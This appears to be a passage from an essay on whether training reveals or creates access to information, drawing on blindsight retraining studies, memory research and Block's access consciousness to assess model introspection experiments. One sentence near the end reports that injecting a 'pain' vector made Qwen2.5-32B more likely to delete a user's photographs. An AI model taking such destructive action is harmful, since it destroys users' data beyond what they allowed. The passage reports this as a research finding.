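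Recall after a category name is better evidence of an existing path than recall after a relearning trial, because the name does not contain the answer. It still leaves some doubt about the kind of path, because a student who sees "weapons" might think of several weapons and pick the one that seems familiar. Tulving and Pearlstone's check rules out blind guessing, but not a search that ends in recognition. Xia and colleagues could not rule out a similar search when the letter *u* led Qwen to "unilateralism".

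### Retraining vision in the blind field

Researchers have also tried training people with damage to the primary visual cortex. *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia*, a review of treatments for the loss of half the visual field, describes the hypothesis that training might make their unconscious vision conscious.

Sahraie, Trevethan and colleagues (2006) had 12 patients practise with patterns shown inside their blind areas, using the narrow range of detail and flicker to which blindsight responds. *Increased sensitivity after repeated stimulation of residual spatial channels in blindsight* reports that sensitivity improved even deep inside the blind area. This matters because earlier studies had usually shown stimuli near the edge, where patients could have moved them into view by shifting their gaze, according to Scientific American's *Practice Improves Vision in the Cortically Blind*.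 The 12 patients received no feedback, so the training did not teach them which answers were right, but repeated exposure could still have changed how their brains processed the patterns.

Huxlin, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *Perceptual Relearning of Complex Visual Motion after V1 Damage in Humans*, trained five adults to judge whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right overall. The training took nine to 18 months, according to HealthDay's *Repetitive Training Offers Benefits After Cortex Damage*. By the end, the patients performed normally at the trained locations. Huxlin and colleagues found that this improvement required training in the blind field itself, so general practice at the task is an unlikely explanation.

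In *Beyond Blindsight*, Das, Tadin and Huxlin (2014) trained nine patients to judge stripes that did not move or flicker, which put them outside the range of normal blindsight. One patient had had a stroke almost 19 years earlier. In each session, a patient made 300 judgements at one location in the blind field, and a tone after each one indicated whether it was right. Patients did one session at each of two locations on at least five days a week, or at least 3,000 judgements a week. At that rate, nine months of training would include nearly 60,000 judgements at each location.

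Three patients practised only with stationary stripes. At first they correctly told vertical from horizontal in 56% of trials, close to the 50% expected from guessing. After training they scored about 90%, much as they did in their intact field. They could also tell which way stripes were drifting, although they had not practised this. To judge the direction of a cloud of dots, they needed about 85% of the dots to move together, compared with 22% in their intact field.

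The other six patients practised with stripes at one location and moving dots at another. Their judgements of moving dots recovered to the level of the intact field at both locations, including the one where they had trained only with stripes. Neither group fully recovered the ability to judge small differences in angle or to see faint patterns. Yang, Saionz and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Restoration of Contrast Sensitivity with Training after V1 Damage in Humans*, likewise describe only partial recovery of contrast sensitivity after training.

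Patients in the classic demonstrations of blindsight guess well about things they say they cannot see. But according to Das and colleagues, all 13 patients whom their study and Huxlin's tested on complex motion before training performed at chance, so no successful guess showed in advance that the information was there. Because these patients could already report the direction of motion in their intact field, they did not have to learn the task or the answers. The training had to change what they could do with signals from one part of the visual field.

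Training also changed what patients noticed. *Spared perilesional V1 activity underlies training-induced recovery of luminance detection sensitivity* (2021) mapped patients' visual fields with a standard clinical test in which people press a button whenever they notice a spot of light. Before training, the blind area averaged 601 square degrees. After training, sensitivity had clearly improved over an average of 109 square degrees, in both trained and untrained regions. In *Evidence for perceptual learning with repeated stimulation*, which used a method like that of Sahraie and colleagues, the improvement was confined to the stimulated region.

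### Spared pathways or changed ones

Researchers disagree about how the training works. The 2021 study attributes the recovery of light detection to surviving parts of the primary visual cortex next to the damage. Huxlin and colleagues think the learning most likely takes place in visual areas outside the primary cortex. Lam, Fahrenthold and colleagues found that patients could recover even when the damage extended to several of those areas (*Training-induced recovery of motion perception after occipital stroke despite V1-V4 damage*, 2025). A Grantome summary of one of Huxlin's research grants lists three possible mechanisms, one of which is that training changes how the brain reads out the remaining signals.

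Brain scans have not resolved this. *Increased Visual Sensitivity and Occipital Activity in Patients With Hemianopia* (Ajina, Jünemann and colleagues, 2021) found that visual sensitivity and activity at the back of the brain both increased after training. But in a small pilot study, *Visual training in hemianopia alters neural activity* (2018), activity changed and patients performed no better. So a change in activity after training is not enough to identify the cause of a recovery.

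The rival explanations are partly compatible. Surviving cells could have preserved a signal, and altered connections could now let patients use it. Patients also differ in what their strokes destroyed, so the same training may work in different ways for different patients.

Training probably doesn't simply restore the old pathway. When people with normal vision look towards a patch of moving dots, their eyes involuntarily start to follow the motion. *Perceptual restoration fails to recover unconscious processing for smooth eye movements* (2022) tested this response in 11 patients after training. The patients could again judge motion at some locations in the blind field, but their eyes still did not involuntarily follow motion there. If training had removed a single obstruction early in the pathway, both abilities would probably have returned. Training seems instead to have made the signal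 usable for the kind of judgement the patients had practised.

The amount of training these patients needed doesn't settle the matter either. Tens of thousands of trials could mean that the brain had to build new connections, or that it had to learn to use a very weak signal through existing ones.

### The cost of using information and the cost of learning to use it

Whether any of this information was accessible before training depends partly on what "accessible" means. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, Kirsh (1990) defines a related idea, explicit information. Information is explicit for someone to the extent that they can extract it with little computation. The numeral 7 represents the number seven explicitly. "The cube root of 343" determines the same number, but most people have to work it out, so for them the information is less explicit. For someone who has memorized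 the cubes, there is hardly any difference between the two expressions.

Explicitness in this sense, like V-information, depends on the reader as well as the representation. "The cube root of 343" becomes more explicit to someone who memorizes the cubes, although the expression stays the same. Similarly, training can make an internal state more explicit to the model's later layers without changing the state.

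Kirsh's account concerns how much work it takes to extract information, whereas a fine-tuning budget measures how much training it takes to learn to extract it. One can be small when the other is large. A child can learn long division in a few lessons and still need a minute for each problem. A radiologist may train for years and then spot a fracture at a glance. Choo and colleagues' probes needed 1,600 labelled requests for training, but afterwards they only had to compute a few weighted sums. A small training budget therefore doesn't show that the information was already explicit before training.

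### Poised content and the superblindsighter

The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *Confusion about consciousness*, gives a more demanding definition of access. He calls a state access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. These conditions are jointly sufficient, but Block doesn't treat speech as necessary, because he wants to allow that animals without language, such as chimpanzees, can have access-conscious states. He distinguishes access consciousness from conscious experience.

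A blindsight patient who correctly guesses that there is an X in the blind field does not meet this definition. The information affects the guess, but the patient can't reason from it. For example, a thirsty patient won't reach for a glass of water in the blind field. Once the patient hears and believes the guess, they can reason from the fact that there is an X, but Block counts that belief as a new state, distinct from the one that produced the guess. A model that writes "pain" and then reasons from the word may be in a similar position. Its access to the word doesn't imply that it had access to the state that caused it to write the word.

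Block then imagines a *superblindsighter*, a patient trained to prompt himself to guess, without being asked or given a choice of answers. The knowledge that there is a horizontal line in his blind field comes to mind as the solution to a problem sometimes does, although he says he doesn't see the line. Block counts this content as access-conscious. He knows of no clear real case, and the patients in the training studies aren't examples, because they couldn't guess reliably at the start.

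The superblindsighter's visual system could respond to the line in the same way before and after his training, but the rest of his mind can now use that response differently. On Block's definition, then, training can give someone access to information that was already influencing his guesses. The training in the example need not be long. If a patient could learn in an afternoon to ask himself what was there, he would still have lacked access that morning.

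### Was it accessible before training?

There is a good case for treating accessibility as a matter of degree. One person may remember a word unaided, another may need the category name, and a third may need to see the word again. To get information out of a model, a researcher may have to reword the question, add a hint, put 30 examples in the prompt or train an adapter. Any cutoff for calling information inaccessible will seem arbitrary, and a yes-or-no answer discards these differences. Block writes that "access comes in various degrees and kinds", and says he excludes blindsight guesses mainly for the purposes of his argument.

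But a single scale of access may not exist. Block describes patients with alexia who can read only letter by letter but can often guess something about the meaning of a word shown too briefly for them to read. One of them became worse at these guesses as his reading improved. Others guessed better after seeing a word for a quarter of a second than after two seconds. Block speculates that with more time, deliberate reading takes over and keeps the less conscious process from affecting the answer. More information can apparently make one way of reaching an answer less effective, so it is hard to say whether the word became more or less accessible overall.

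A graded definition can also be too broad. Rubin and colleagues' probe could partly locate a disturbed sentence from the states of a network with random weights. If information is accessible to some degree whenever training could bring it out, then the sentence's location was accessible to some degree even to that network.

On a strict definition, information is accessible at a given time only if the system could have used it then without first learning how. This fits the word "poised". Block compares a thought that is accessible now but not later to his car, which he can use until his wife takes it.

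Under the strict definition, the date matters. Yang and colleagues note that some patients can still make certain judgements in the blind field soon after a stroke. A patient who loses this ability and regains it through training a year later has also lost and regained access. A successful test after the training would not reveal the earlier access or its loss.

Under the strict definition, it is hard to separate using an ability from acquiring one. With models, one can draw the line at changes to the weights, but a prompt with enough examples can also teach a model something. Changes to the brain can't serve as the line for people, because ordinary experience causes them too. The best remedy is to state the conditions under which the information was accessible, as Tulving and Pearlstone did. "Accessible when given the category name" is a clear claim about a student who has had no further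 lessons. Similarly, one can say that the length of a line was accessible to Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the task called for it.

What the argument from a small amount of training can prove depends on how we define "accessible". If it has the graded sense, that a little training is enough, then the conclusion that X was accessible follows at once, but it only restates the result and gives no reason to believe in an output block. If it has the strict sense, that the untrained model could already use X, the conclusion would be informative, but it doesn't follow, because the training may have built the route. The argument seems convincing only when we establish the conclusion in the graded sense and then read it in the strict sense.

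### Trained reports as evidence of access consciousness

If a trained model correctly reports an internal state in new situations, and controls rule out the text as the source of the report, that is evidence that the state's content can control the model's speech after training. Control of speech is the condition to which Block gives the least weight. Ferrara's adapters learned to answer a question about what had changed, but this does not show that the models could also use the answer in reasoning or in choosing what to do.

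A further test could give the trained model rules that were not in its training data, such as "add the two numbers if the state resembles pain, and multiply them if it resembles sadness". The model would have to answer with only the final number. If it could follow many such rules, its access would go beyond a learned link between a vector and a word. If it succeeded only after writing "pain", it might be reasoning from its own words, like the patient who hears his guess.

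Block's definition allows access without speech, so a model's failure to report information before training is weaker evidence that it lacks access than it seems. Influence on behaviour doesn't prove access either. The pain vector made Qwen2.5-32B much more likely to delete a user's photographs, but information can also influence a blindsight patient's guess without being available for reasoning. The influence would count as access in Block's sense only if it were part of rational control, with the model able to use the information in whatever way the task required.

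The amount of training needed is only indirect evidence of earlier access, because interpreting it requires knowing how much training a system with no route to the information would need. Tests on the model before this training are more direct. Researchers could give it the same arithmetic rules while injecting the pain or sadness vector and keeping the text unchanged. If it followed a variety of rules correctly, that would be evidence of access before training, even if the model never named the state and an adapter later needed many updates to make it do so.
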